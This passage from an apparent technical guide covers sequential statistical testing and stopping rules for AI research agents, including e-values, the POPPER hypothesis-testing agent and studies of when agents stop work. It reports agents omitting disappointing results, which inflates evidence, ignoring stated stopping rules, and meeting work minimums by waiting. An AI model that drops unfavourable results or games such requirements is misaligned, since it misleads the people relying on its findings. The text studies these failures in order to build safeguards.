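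To allow for stopping, let the agent quit the first time its total reaches 1/α and keep the money. Quitting is the same as multiplying by 1 in every later round, which is also a fair bet, so the average of the final total is still at most 1. By the argument for a single bet, the chance that the total has reached 1/α by round *n* is at most α. This holds for every *n*, so under the null

P(*E*ₙ ≥ 1/α for some *n*) ≤ α.

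An agent can check its e-value after every run and stop at any point. If there is no real effect, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

Wald's likelihood ratio is a product of this kind, because each pair multiplies it by a number that averages exactly 1 under the null. In the running example, the ratio is 5.0 after session 2 and, with a steady lead of 0.8 points, would pass 20 at pair 38. Wald could use a limit of 16 because his test also ends if the ratio falls to 0.21. An agent that is free to stop at any time needs a larger lead. To reach 20 at pair 40, it would need an average lead of 0.77 points, whereas a single fixed test needs 0.62, even though that test also checks for a difference in the other direction.

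The agent has to choose its bet before it sees the outcome. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a researcher flips a fair coin up to 500 times and declares it biased if the ratio ever reaches 20. The researcher wrongly declared the coin biased in 4.2% of runs when the alternative was fixed in advance, and in 22.5% when the alternative was repeatedly refitted to the flips so far. A badly chosen alternative doesn't raise the false positive rate, but it can hide a real effect. If the researcher bets on 80% heads and the true figure is 55%, the ratio tends to shrink even though the coin is biased.

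E-values can also help a laboratory judge the agent itself. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, consider an agent that makes a series of changes to a live system, where only noisy experiments can show whether each change helped. They give each change two e-values, one that grows if the change helped and one that grows if it didn't, and use them to bound how many of the agent's decisions were right. The bounds hold even if someone shuts the agent down because its results look bad.

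### POPPER, an agent that tests hypotheses with e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a research agent built around this guarantee. POPPER receives a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein immune cells use as a signal). A design agent proposes a test whose null hypothesis should be true if the main null hypothesis is true. This agent has the results of earlier tests and a description of the available data, but not the data itself. Another model scores each proposal for relevance and rejects weak ones. An execution agent then writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value.

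POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. With κ = 0.5 this becomes

*e* = 0.5/√*p*.

If the null is true and the p-value is exact, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the e-value 0.5/√*p* averages exactly 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values and treats the hypothesis as validated if the product reaches 1/α. Otherwise it keeps testing until no tests are left.

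For ZAP70, the first test looked for physical interactions with proteins related to interleukin-2. Its p-value was 1.0, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second test found that ZAP70 was active in the same tissues as related genes, with p = 0.0088 and e = 5.33, which raised the combined e-value to 2.67. The third test failed to produce a p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, had p = 0.00047 and e = 23.1.

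The product of the three e-values is about 61.5, but Huang and colleagues report a total of 30.78. Apart from rounding, the figures match only if the failed round counted as 0.5, as though its p-value had been 1. The paper's algorithm instead leaves failed rounds out. Both totals lead to the same conclusion here, because the test used α = 0.1 and needed a total of only 10. But counting a failure as 0.5 is safer, because 0.5 is the lowest value the formula can give and so cannot exaggerate the evidence, whatever caused the failure.

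To measure false positives, the team shuffled the columns of real datasets so that no true relationships remained. One benchmark, DiscoveryBench, contains hypotheses from published research in six fields. The other two benchmarks concern genes that might regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. The table also gives POPPER's power, the share of true hypotheses it validated.

| α = 10% | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
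|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives: POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| False positives: p-values combined by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Power: POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Fisher's method is a standard way to combine independent p-values, but it does not allow for optional stopping. POPPER's own false positive rate on DiscoveryBench is slightly above 10%, and the excess is well within the variation between repeated runs. These results used Claude Sonnet 3.5, now a very old model, and depended heavily on that choice. With the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, false positives reached 78% on the interleukin-2 hypotheses. The mathematics was the same, so the weaker model must have been supplying invalid tests.

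Nine computational biologists also worked on the interleukin-2 hypotheses, doing two tasks each. POPPER's error rate and power were close to theirs, and it finished 9.7 times faster while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The team found no significant difference in accuracy, but with only nine true and nine false hypotheses, they would have detected only a very large one.

Even with a low error rate for each hypothesis, most validated hypotheses can be false. Suppose an agent generates 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. With 60% power and a 10% error rate, POPPER would validate 6 true ones and 9 false ones. Huang and colleagues warn about this problem and suggest a Bonferroni correction for the number of hypotheses.

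### Three ways to break the guarantee

The guarantee rests on three assumptions, and an agent can break each of them without noticing.

**If the main null is true, the null of each smaller test must also be true.** In one false positive, POPPER's design agent proposed checking whether variants near the gene RAB39A affected immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of immune cell that may not produce interleukin-2. The p-value was tiny but irrelevant to the hypothesis. In the running example, an agent would make the same mistake if it counted faster training as evidence of higher accuracy.

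The relevance check reduces this risk but is too lenient. It rated about 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly relevant, whereas human raters passed 77%. A set of 128 failed runs included both missed effects and false positives. Tests that did not follow from the hypothesis contributed to 17% of these runs, and misreading a p-value, the most common problem, contributed to 36%. The analysis found no p-hacking.

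**Each e-value must be fair given what the agent already knows.** The agent therefore has to choose each test before it sees the data for it. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments with no real effect, revising their analysis over ten rounds. When they could see the complete data, they reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. When they had to fix each round's analysis before that round's data arrived, the range was 5.4% to 7.9%. Running the analyses from the second condition on the complete data and keeping the most significant one raised the range to 8.8% to 12.1%. The improvement therefore came from fixing each analysis before seeing its data, not from better analyses.

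POPPER hides the data from the design agent, but this does not help if a later round reuses the same data. In the paper's example about the gene GRAP2, the first three completed tests all used the same table of gene activity across tissues. The first and third both measured how closely GRAP2 tracked interleukin-2, the third after adjusting for general gene activity, and their p-values were 0.031 and 0.028. With the second test's 0.18, the formula gives a total of 9.9, just short of the 10 needed. But once the first test had come out well, the third was very likely to do so too, so it was no longer a fair bet. The hypothesis was true in this case, and POPPER ran at most five tests per hypothesis, but the error could grow in longer runs.

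An agent can mistakenly count the same data twice when it combines results across sessions. Suppose it calculates a likelihood ratio of 5.0 from all 20 pairs in session 2, then multiplies it by the 2.7 recorded in its notes from session 1. The result is over 13, but it counts the first ten pairs twice. The harness can prevent this by calculating each new e-value from new runs only. If several tests must share the same data, the agent can choose them all beforehand and average their e-values instead of multiplying them. The average is a valid e-value however closely the tests are related.

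The assumption also requires that the data played no part in training the models, which is hard to ensure for public databases.

**The decision to stop must depend only on the results so far, and the total must include every round.** The formula gives an e-value below 1 whenever the p-value is above 0.25. If an agent treats all such rounds as failed and drops them, the average e-value per round under the null rises from 1 to 1.25, and the average total after five rounds is about 3. More importantly, the total can then only go up, so with enough rounds the agent will validate any hypothesis.

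An agent can leave out a disappointing result without bad intentions, for example if it decides afterward that the test was badly designed and runs another. The harness should therefore record each round before the test runs, and give it the lowest possible e-value if no result arrives.

### Stopping for significance, precision or futility

With a valid measure of evidence, the agent can stop at any time, but it still needs a rule for when to stop. Molitor and colleagues describe three. A significance rule ends the study when the evidence against the null crosses a threshold. A precision rule ends it when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough, whether or not the interval includes zero. A hybrid rule ends it when both conditions are met.

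The significance rule saves the most data when the effect is larger than expected. In simulations based on typical published studies, a moderate effect often gave at least a 50% chance of stopping before the planned maximum, and the average saving was often more than 25% of the sample. When the true effect was twice the size the study was designed to detect, the saving was close to 65%.

The drawback of continuous monitoring is that it requires wider intervals. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about which asylum seekers their countries should admit. With conventional intervals, 24 of 27 effects differed from zero, but with intervals that allow continuous monitoring, only 20 did. The strongest effects appeared under both methods. Some, such as the effect of the applicant's reason for migrating, were clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming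 from Syria became clear after about 5,800.

Stopping for significance also exaggerates the effect. In the running example with Pocock's boundary, an agent that stops at the first look must have seen a lead of at least 1.49 points. If the true lead is 0.8 points, the agent will report at least 1.86 times the true lead. A paper should therefore state that the study stopped early and which stopping rule it used.

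A precision rule has much less of this problem, because the width of the interval depends mainly on the noise and hardly on which method is ahead. A null result is also informative, because a narrow interval around zero rules out any sizeable effect. But the rule can require many pairs, about 62 to estimate the lead to within half a point either way.

None of the three rules ends a study early because the effect is probably absent. If the methods are equally good, an agent with only a significance rule will nearly always use up its whole budget. Clinical trials therefore often add a futility rule, which ends the study when it is unlikely to succeed. Many futility rules use conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far, and stop the study if it falls below 10% or 20%.

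Conditional power requires an assumption about the data still to come. Suppose the average lead after 20 pairs is only 0.1 points. If the remaining 20 pairs average the 0.8-point lead originally hoped for, the chance of a significant result after all 40 is about 22%. If they follow the current trend, it is about 1%. An agent that chooses the assumption after seeing the first 20 pairs can justify either stopping or continuing, so the plan should state the assumption in advance.

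Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke that planned for 1,400 patients and four early looks at the data. At the first look, the trial would stop for futility only if the p-value was at least 0.949, but by the fourth, a p-value of 0.293 was enough. The trial stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients. Outcomes were good for 20.5% of those on intensive treatment and 21.6% of the others.

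Stopping for futility lowers power but does not raise the false positive rate, because it only removes chances to declare success. In the simulations of A/B tests, a naive futility rule pushed power well below its 80% target. Agents that drop an idea after one small test, as those in the shadow evaluations did, are in effect using a very aggressive futility rule. Deciding when to give up a whole line of work also depends on what else the agent could do.

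The futility rule in the glucose trial was non-binding, so the investigators could overrule it for other reasons. This design also suits an agent that may ignore its instructions. If the threshold for success is calculated as though the futility rule did not exist, the false positive rate stays within 5% even if the agent ignores the rule and continues.

Telling an agent which significance level to use is a weaker safeguard than fixing the test itself. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had four agents choose forecasting models and decide whether the evidence showed that financial returns were predictable. Naming a significance level reduced the agents' high false positive rates, but they missed more real effects and still decided how to carry out the test. A fixed test of their forecasts on held-out data gave no more than 5% false positives. However,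 it was not very sensitive, and it detected only 25% to 28% of weak real effects for the two commercial models.

### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Many Bayesian statisticians think that the stopping rule doesn't affect how strongly the data support a hypothesis. Suppose two agents compare a new method with a baseline on problems that only one of them solves. Each agent finds 12 such problems, of which the new method solves nine and the baseline three. The first agent had planned to stop after 12 problems, and the second had planned to stop when the baseline won for the third time. If the methods are equally good, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new method is 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second. Only the second agent can report a result that is significant at the 5% level, although both have the same data.

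This conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in a sample is contained in the likelihood function. That function gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. If the new method wins each problem with probability θ, the likelihood is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. These differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons between values of θ, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion under both plans. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the principle from two more widely accepted ones, one of which is roughly that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant. By 1970 he had rejected the likelihood principle because it conflicted with the control of error rates.

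The philosopher Deborah Mayo is also mainly concerned with error rates. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she considers the charge that orthodox statisticians are inconsistent because they condemn hunting for significance but accept some tests that nobody specified in advance. She answers that advance specification matters when its absence changes how easily a test could have produced a good result from a false hypothesis. Optional stopping with an unadjusted test clearly changes this. An agent that compares two methods and collects data until its 95% interval for the difference excludes zero will always succeed in the end, even if the methods are equal. A Bayesian who starts by treating all possible differences as equally likely gets the same interval, and so will eventually be at least 97.5% sure that one of two equal methods is better.

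A Bayesian can reply that this prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, is a poor choice. Anyone who thinks the methods might be equally good should give that possibility, the null hypothesis, some weight. They can then use a Bayes factor, which is the average probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. If the null specifies a single exact value, such as a 50% chance of heads, a Bayes factor with a fixed prior is also an e-value, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when the null is true. Bayesians and frequentists can use the same number in this case, though they interpret it differently.

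The prior still matters a lot. If an agent assumes that half its ideas work and stops when the Bayes factor reaches 20, it will be about 95% sure that the idea works. But if only one idea in ten works, the correct probability is 69%, and nearly a third of the agent's claims will be false. An agent that chooses the prior after seeing the data can do even worse. To work out the best time to stop, a Bayesian also needs a model of the data and a utility function that weighs the value of further results against the resources needed to get them. A laboratory would have to fix these in advance too.

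Applying the likelihood principle also requires readers to have all the data. Suppose an agent starts the comparison five times, abandons the four attempts that begin badly and reports only the fifth. A Bayesian should combine the results of all five, but can't if the other four are unreported. So even a laboratory that rejects error rates as a way to judge evidence needs a record of every run.

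## Rules for when to stop working on a task

Suppose the new method in the running example leads by 0.5 points after all 40 pairs. Under the registered plan, the agent reports "no clear difference" and collects no more data. It still has to decide whether to tune the method further, try another one or write the paper. A wrong choice may waste most of the budget or lead the agent to abandon a good idea, but it doesn't make noise look like a finding, as optional stopping can.

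King says an agent can end a line of research when it has met a practical goal, when it has told the competing hypotheses apart well enough, when further experiments would probably yield too little information for their cost, or when the results show that the problem needs a different formulation. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) treats a case like the last one as a separate decision, called refusal. If every model the system is choosing between is wrong, it should stop making claims and alert someone instead of picking the best of them.

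### What one more step is worth

In principle, an agent should take another step if the expected gain is worth more than the resources the step would use. Suppose it takes 10 GPU-hours to test a variant of the training method, and the laboratory would give up to 200 GPU-hours for a variant that works. Then a test is worth running if its chance of success is above 5%.

The difficulty is estimating that chance. Say the agent starts out 50% sure that the general approach is sound, and thinks that each variant of a sound approach has a 20% chance of working. After *n* failures, the chance that the next variant works is

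0.2 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1).

An agent might start out 50% sure that an approach works, expect each attempt to succeed 20% of the time if it does, and plan to stop once the next attempt's chance of success falls below 5%. That chance is 10% at the start, 5.8% after four failures and 4.9% after five, so the agent should give up after the fifth. If it had started out 80% sure, it would continue until the twelfth failure. Both starting figures are guesses, and an agent that has already spent days on an approach can easily find reasons for the higher one.

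The calculation also looks only one step ahead, so it undervalues a change that pays off only in combination with a second one.

An agent with a limit fixed in advance, such as five failures, doesn't have to re-estimate after each result what it would gain by continuing. The limit only helps if the agent can recognise a failure and stops when it reaches the limit.

### Agents that know a source has failed

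*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent can recognize an unproductive tuning effort from its logs and recommend ending it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured recognition and action separately and found a wide gap between them.

The agents answer questions that need facts from two different paragraphs. Each agent has eight actions, and can use each one to search a small collection of text, look up a keyword or give its final answer. To make the search tool fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs the tool failed every time. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, worked throughout, or failed from the third result on. An agent that always gave up on the tool at the first bad result would therefore do badly in some runs, as would one that never gave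 up on it.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the run. Wherever they recorded these judgments, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five "useless" judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

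Overestimating the value of more searching may not fully explain why the agents continued. Zhang and colleagues asked three small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. One overestimated its chances if it continued, but another overestimated its chances if it answered. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering. Answering after five useless results would have succeeded 15% to 17% of the time for these models, against at most 7% for what they actually did.

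### Telling evidence from the clock

An agent that stops may be responding to the evidence or only to how many steps it has taken. If a source fails from the start, useless results accumulate with every step, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action will appear to be responding to the failures.

The time-matched contrast removes this confusion by comparing decisions at the same step. Take two runs after five results. In one, the agent has judged all five useless. In the other, it judged the second useful and the three since then useless. An agent that goes by the current run of failures should be more likely to stop in the first case. One that goes by the clock should be equally likely to stop in both. The contrast is

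Δ = P(answers | every result so far useless) − P(answers | latest useless, an earlier one useful),

pooled over decisions after three to six results. It is positive for an agent that stops on accumulated failures and zero for one that stops at a fixed time. It can be negative if the agent answers because it found something useful earlier. A separate statistical model allowed for this, and still found that another useless result made the unaided small models no more likely to answer.

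The researchers then tried several ways to make agents stop. The table gives Δ for the four open models they tested most fully.

| What the agent was told, or what the harness did | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, plus a budget of eight actions with a counter | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
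| Permission, plus a stated rule: answer after five useless results in a row | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| The budget, plus a price of 0.05 points per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| An enforced rule: after five in a row, the harness allows only an answer | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The last row is positive by design because the harness stops the agent on exactly this evidence, so the other rows are more informative. Permission to stop made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but indiscriminately. On 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result. The stated rule had the same threshold as the enforced one, but only two models followed it, and only in part. Even showing the agent a running count did not make it stop based on that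 count.

By success rate alone, the stated budget looks about as good as the enforced rule. Averaged over all kinds of source, Qwen3-8B answered 46.4% of questions correctly with the budget and 47.4% with the rule, while Qwen2.5-7B did better with the budget than with the rule. The two work differently when the budget is doubled from 8 actions to 16, as the next table shows for sources that never recover. Each cell gives the figure for 8 actions, then for 16.

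| | Budget stated: median action at which it answers | Budget stated: tool calls | Enforced rule: median action | Enforced rule: tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 2 → 2 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

When told the budget, the three smaller models put off answering until the new deadline. They made about twice as many calls but were not right more often. A laboratory that gives such an agent more time should expect it to use that time on a dead source.

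The enforced rule helped modestly, raising average success by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the three smaller models. It beat a version that acted on random judgments by only 1.1 to 2.9 points, so part of the gain came from making the agent answer at all. Combining the rule with a stated budget worked about as well as either alone, or better.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best when each call had a price. It got 66% of questions right, against 61% with the enforced rule, even though it answered almost regardless of the evidence. The comparison slightly favors the price because those runs came later and handled formatting errors better. Still, an agent can do well without tracking the evidence when guessing from memory is free and often right.

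Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had started failing at the third result (95% interval 5 to 18). In a separate run of the same questions, the enforced rule triggered on 65 of the 100 questions with a permanently failing source. Without the rule, Sonnet 5 used up its budget on 29 of those 65. The rule raised its success on failing sources from 40% to 51%, but the gain across all kinds of source was not statistically significant. Newer models may close more of the gap, though extended reasoning alone did not close it for Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, it answered 97% of questions with a permanently failing source, but it also answered too early on 47% of questions where the source was about to recover.

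In these tests, leaving the source meant giving up on evidence altogether. A research agent can usually try another approach, so Zhang and colleagues added a slower backup search that always worked. When the main search failed, the two Qwen3 models usually switched to the backup after the first bad result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions, and it answered 5% correctly, compared with 50% when the main search worked. Llama's accuracy was 22% when the harness disabled the failing main search after five useless results.

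### When the work already passes its tests

Agents also keep working after they have succeeded. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied about 6,000 runs in which eight open models fixed faults in real software. An agent tests its own changes as it works, and hidden tests later determine whether the fix is correct. The researchers replayed the recorded commands and ran the hidden tests on the code at intermediate points.

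A rule that only ends a run can't affect anything that happened before the stop, so the researchers could use the recordings to work out what the agent would have submitted under each rule and how much the rule would have saved. Comparing the same run with and without the rule also removes most of the noise. The researchers needed 56 tasks to detect a change of two percentage points in the share of faults fixed, but would have needed nearly 1,200 if they had run new agents.

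In the mini-SWE-agent harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its tests first passed. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs, yet in 80% to 87% of runs the agent submitted the same code it had when the tests first passed. The most promising stopping rule, "twice passed", submits the code once it has passed two tests with no changes in between. In a preregistered replication on 386 new runs, the rule saved 22.8% of the cost but lowered the share of faults fixed by 1.0 percentage point.

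A one-point loss is within the two points the team had decided to accept. But the lower end of the 95% interval also had to be within that limit, and it wasn't, so they could not establish that the rule is about as good as letting the agent finish. An earlier analysis had passed this test because it mistakenly left out some of the agents' final edits. Stopping at the first pass saved 24% to 31% but lost up to 3.9 points.

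Telling the agent to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed cut the cost by only 8.4%. When Yang and colleagues had the agent choose whether to submit or continue when the tests first passed, it chose to submit in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In most of the others, its code was already correct. Letting a fresh context of the same model decide, given only the problem, the code and the test output, cut the cost by 14.0%, whereas the "twice passed" rule would have cut it by 20.8%. The fresh context chose to continue on 160 of 272 fixes that were already correct. The team also fine-tuned agents to imitate the rule, which saved more than prompting did.

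They tried to estimate the gain from continuing as well. A learned policy predicted the chance that the code was correct now, the chance that it would be correct at the end, and the remaining cost. It stopped the run when

value of a fix × (chance at the end − chance now) ≤ remaining cost.

An agent should make this comparison, but the policy missed its preregistered targets, which included beating the best simple rule.

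### Where stopping loses quality

The same rule can be harmless for one agent and costly for another. Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in the share of faults fixed into three factors:

change = −*r* × *u* × δ.

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, and *u* is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would later have changed its code. The net repair δ is the number of these changes that would turn a wrong fix into a correct one, minus the number that would turn a correct fix into a wrong one, divided by the total number of these changes.

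Suppose a rule stops 600 of 1,000 runs, and the agent would have changed its code in 60 of the 600. Those changes would have repaired 12 faulty fixes and broken 6 working ones. Then *r* = 0.6, *u* = 0.1 and δ = (12 − 6)/60 = 0.1, so the rule loses 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 6 fixes in 1,000 runs. If the agent would have changed its code in 240 of the stopped runs, with the same δ, the rule would lose 24 fixes.

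The measured differences follow this pattern. The "Twice passed" rule lowered Qwen3.6-27B's share of faults fixed by 0.3 points in the mini-SWE-agent harness and 2.8 points in the SWE-agent harness. Changes after the stopping point were about equally useful in both (δ of 0.07 and 0.08), but the agent made them in 10% of stopped runs in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more than they repaired (δ of −0.18), so stopping it early raised its share of faults fixed by 0.9 points.

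A laboratory can read *r* and *u* from ordinary recordings, but it needs the correct answers to measure δ. It also has to decide how many tokens a solved task is worth. In SWE-agent, waiting for one more pass, up to the fourth, was worthwhile only if that value exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.8 to 8.4 million tokens depending on the pass.

These figures apply to open models with reasoning switched off where possible, and the rule does not help agents that rarely run the standard tests. Passing those tests also did not guarantee a correct fix, since the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs that the rule stopped. In most of these failed runs, stopping did not change the outcome, because the agent would never have corrected the wrong fix.

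### Giving up on a run that will fail

Stopping runs with perfect hindsight could have cut Qwen3.6-27B's cost in mini-SWE-agent by 75%. Almost half of that saving would have come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded. A rule that stops the agent when its own tests pass ends only the failed runs in which those tests passed despite a wrong fix. The agent needs some other sign of failure to stop the rest.

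Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start from a verifier, a model that scores each step of a run. A low score may be a warning, but an agent that stops whenever a score drops below some value will sometimes kill a run that would have succeeded. With a new score at every step, it gets many chances to make this mistake, as with optional stopping. Their method therefore takes "this run will succeed" as the null hypothesis, and after each step calculates

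*M*ₜ = probability of the scores so far in failing runs / probability of the same scores in successful runs.

This is a likelihood ratio like Wald's, and if both probabilities were known exactly it would be an e-value. In practice, the method learns them from past runs with known outcomes. If *q* is the estimated chance that a run with these scores succeeds and π is the share of all runs that do, then

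*M*ₜ = ((1 − *q*)/*q*) × (π/(1 − π)).

For example, if half of all runs succeed and the scores imply that this one has a 20% chance of success, the ratio is 4. If 80% of runs succeed, the same 20% chance is more alarming, and the ratio is 16.

Because the ratio is only an estimate, the usual threshold of 1/α doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms. The method instead finds the highest ratio that each successful past run reached and sets the threshold so that few of those runs would have crossed it. It adds a margin because the number of runs is limited. To keep false alarms to 10% with the paper's settings, it needs at least 49 successful runs to set the threshold, and with fewer it never stops a run.

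With a limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of two-fact questions, the method caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. With the same nominal limit, the raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but wrongly stopped 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the method used 84% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%, which kept 86% of the correct answers. This is little better than skipping a random 16% of the problems, which would on average use 84% of the tokens and keep 84% of the correct answers. The best reported result, on one dataset, kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

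The limit on false alarms also assumes that new runs resemble past ones. A company that trains hundreds of similar models could collect suitable records, but an agent working on a new question doesn't have 49 successful attempts at it to learn from.

### Searches that stall

When past outcomes are unavailable, a harness can check for signs that an agent is repeating earlier work. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) examined seven agents that answer hard questions by searching large collections of documents, in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*. For most of them, the share of relevant documents found levelled off after the first few searches, and later searches increasingly returned documents the agent had already seen. One agent took 23 rounds to give an answer that was available after eight.

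One approach adds a controller, a separate model that receives measures of progress after every search. The most useful measure was novelty, the share of retrieved documents that are new to the run. Another was coverage, the share of the question's requirements that the agent has met, with half credit for partial answers. The controller can let the agent continue, end the search, or intervene by having a model criticise the search so far and propose a very different query.

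On the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, the controller cut searches by the agent Tongyi-DR from 78 to 34 per question and raised its accuracy from 38% to 48%. It cut searches by the best agent, WebWeaver, from 75 to 51 and raised its accuracy from 48% to 51%. Another agent had been stopping too early. With the controller, it searched more and found 31% of the relevant documents instead of 19%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

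These gains don't show that stopping itself was safe. Of the BrowseComp-Plus runs that the controller ended, 35% found more relevant documents than runs without it, and 18% found fewer. Ending a search can't find documents, so the better results must have come from earlier interventions or from chance variation between runs. On another benchmark, NeuCLIR, one agent made half as many searches with the controller and found 43% of the relevant documents instead of 52%. Without the novelty measure, the controller stopped sooner and usually did worse.

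### Research agents that stop too soon

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues followed for six days left most of their budget unspent instead of searching until their last action. In an extreme case described by Fei and colleagues, an agent wrote a hypothesis and a test that could refute it, said it was ready for its next instruction, and ended the run after 65 seconds without doing an experiment.

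Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, found a milder version in agents that tried to improve a model of wildfires. The agents tended to accept the first mechanism that looked defensible and write it up. A longer prompt changed where the search began but not how soon it ended. Since a prompt can't restart an agent that has finished, the researchers built an external loop that checks the work whenever the agent stops and can send it back. In one run, the loop kept the agent from stopping at a result that differed from the baseline by no more than noise. In another, it forced the agent to try combinations it had skipped, but the agent still kept the baseline. These are single cases, and the researchers leave open how often the loop would change an outcome.

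Their work also shows that an agent can stop at the wrong result if its measure of success is too coarse. Two versions of the wildfire model scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within the noise. But the higher-scoring version had become much worse at predicting fires in northern forests, where its score fell by 0.086, compared with only 0.004 for the other version. The loop accepted the lower-scoring version, but a rule that stopped at the highest overall score would have chosen the other.

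Requiring a minimum amount of work also protects against early stopping, but an agent can meet the minimum by waiting. A research prompt in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) therefore counts only the running time of experiments, as recorded by the program that launches them. Under this prompt, waiting or repeating work only to add time does not count as a round of research. The agent still has to judge whether an experiment was worth running, since the running time doesn't show that.

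### Setting limits for a research project

An agent can give up too early and persist too long in the same project. The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped their ambitious ideas after small tests, then kept to a weak approach through fifteen rounds of criticism. An instruction to persist would have helped with the first error but made the second worse.

The best threshold depends on how often apparent failures recover. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at five useless results for sources that recovered after at most three. When they tested sources that recovered only after five, the enforced rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20%, because it forced the model to answer just before the source began to work.

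Research failures are also much harder to recognise than paragraphs about the wrong subject. When the researchers used relevant pages with the key facts removed, the models judged 76% to 97% of them useless, but most still failed to act on those judgments. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or the test was too small. In the running example, ten pairs are usually too few to show a true lead of 0.8 points. If an agent tested five variants with that lead, all five would fail about 27% of the time, and the agent would abandon a good approach.

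In coding, an agent that keeps working after it has succeeded wastes tokens, and a second test takes only minutes. In research, a few unnecessary training runs can cost far more, but stopping too early can mean missing a discovery, which can be a much greater loss than wasted tokens. Few research projects have a test that reliably shows the work is done.

Research agents probably also fail to act on their own judgment that they should stop. The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project wrote that its approach was exhausted, then proposed another variation of it. An enforced rule would have stopped it from continuing this way, though it might not have led to a better idea. The exact thresholds and savings from question answering and coding should not be expected to apply to research.

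For the running example, the laboratory could set a minimum and a maximum amount of work on each approach. The agent may drop a variant only after ten pairs, and only if its average lead is zero or below. This rule would discard a variant with a true lead of 0.8 points about 10% of the time and one with no true lead half the time. After three dropped variants, the harness would block any more of the same kind, and the agent would have to change its approach or write up the failure. The harness should keep the count, and the paper should report every variant. Any variant that looks promising needs a full test on new pairs.

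The upper limit needs an exception for bugs. If the agent finds that a bug in the data loader spoiled all three variants, the three failures are not evidence about the approach. The agent should record the bug and the affected runs in a dated amendment, and the harness should restart the count only after a test confirms the bug.

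## Append-only logs of predictions

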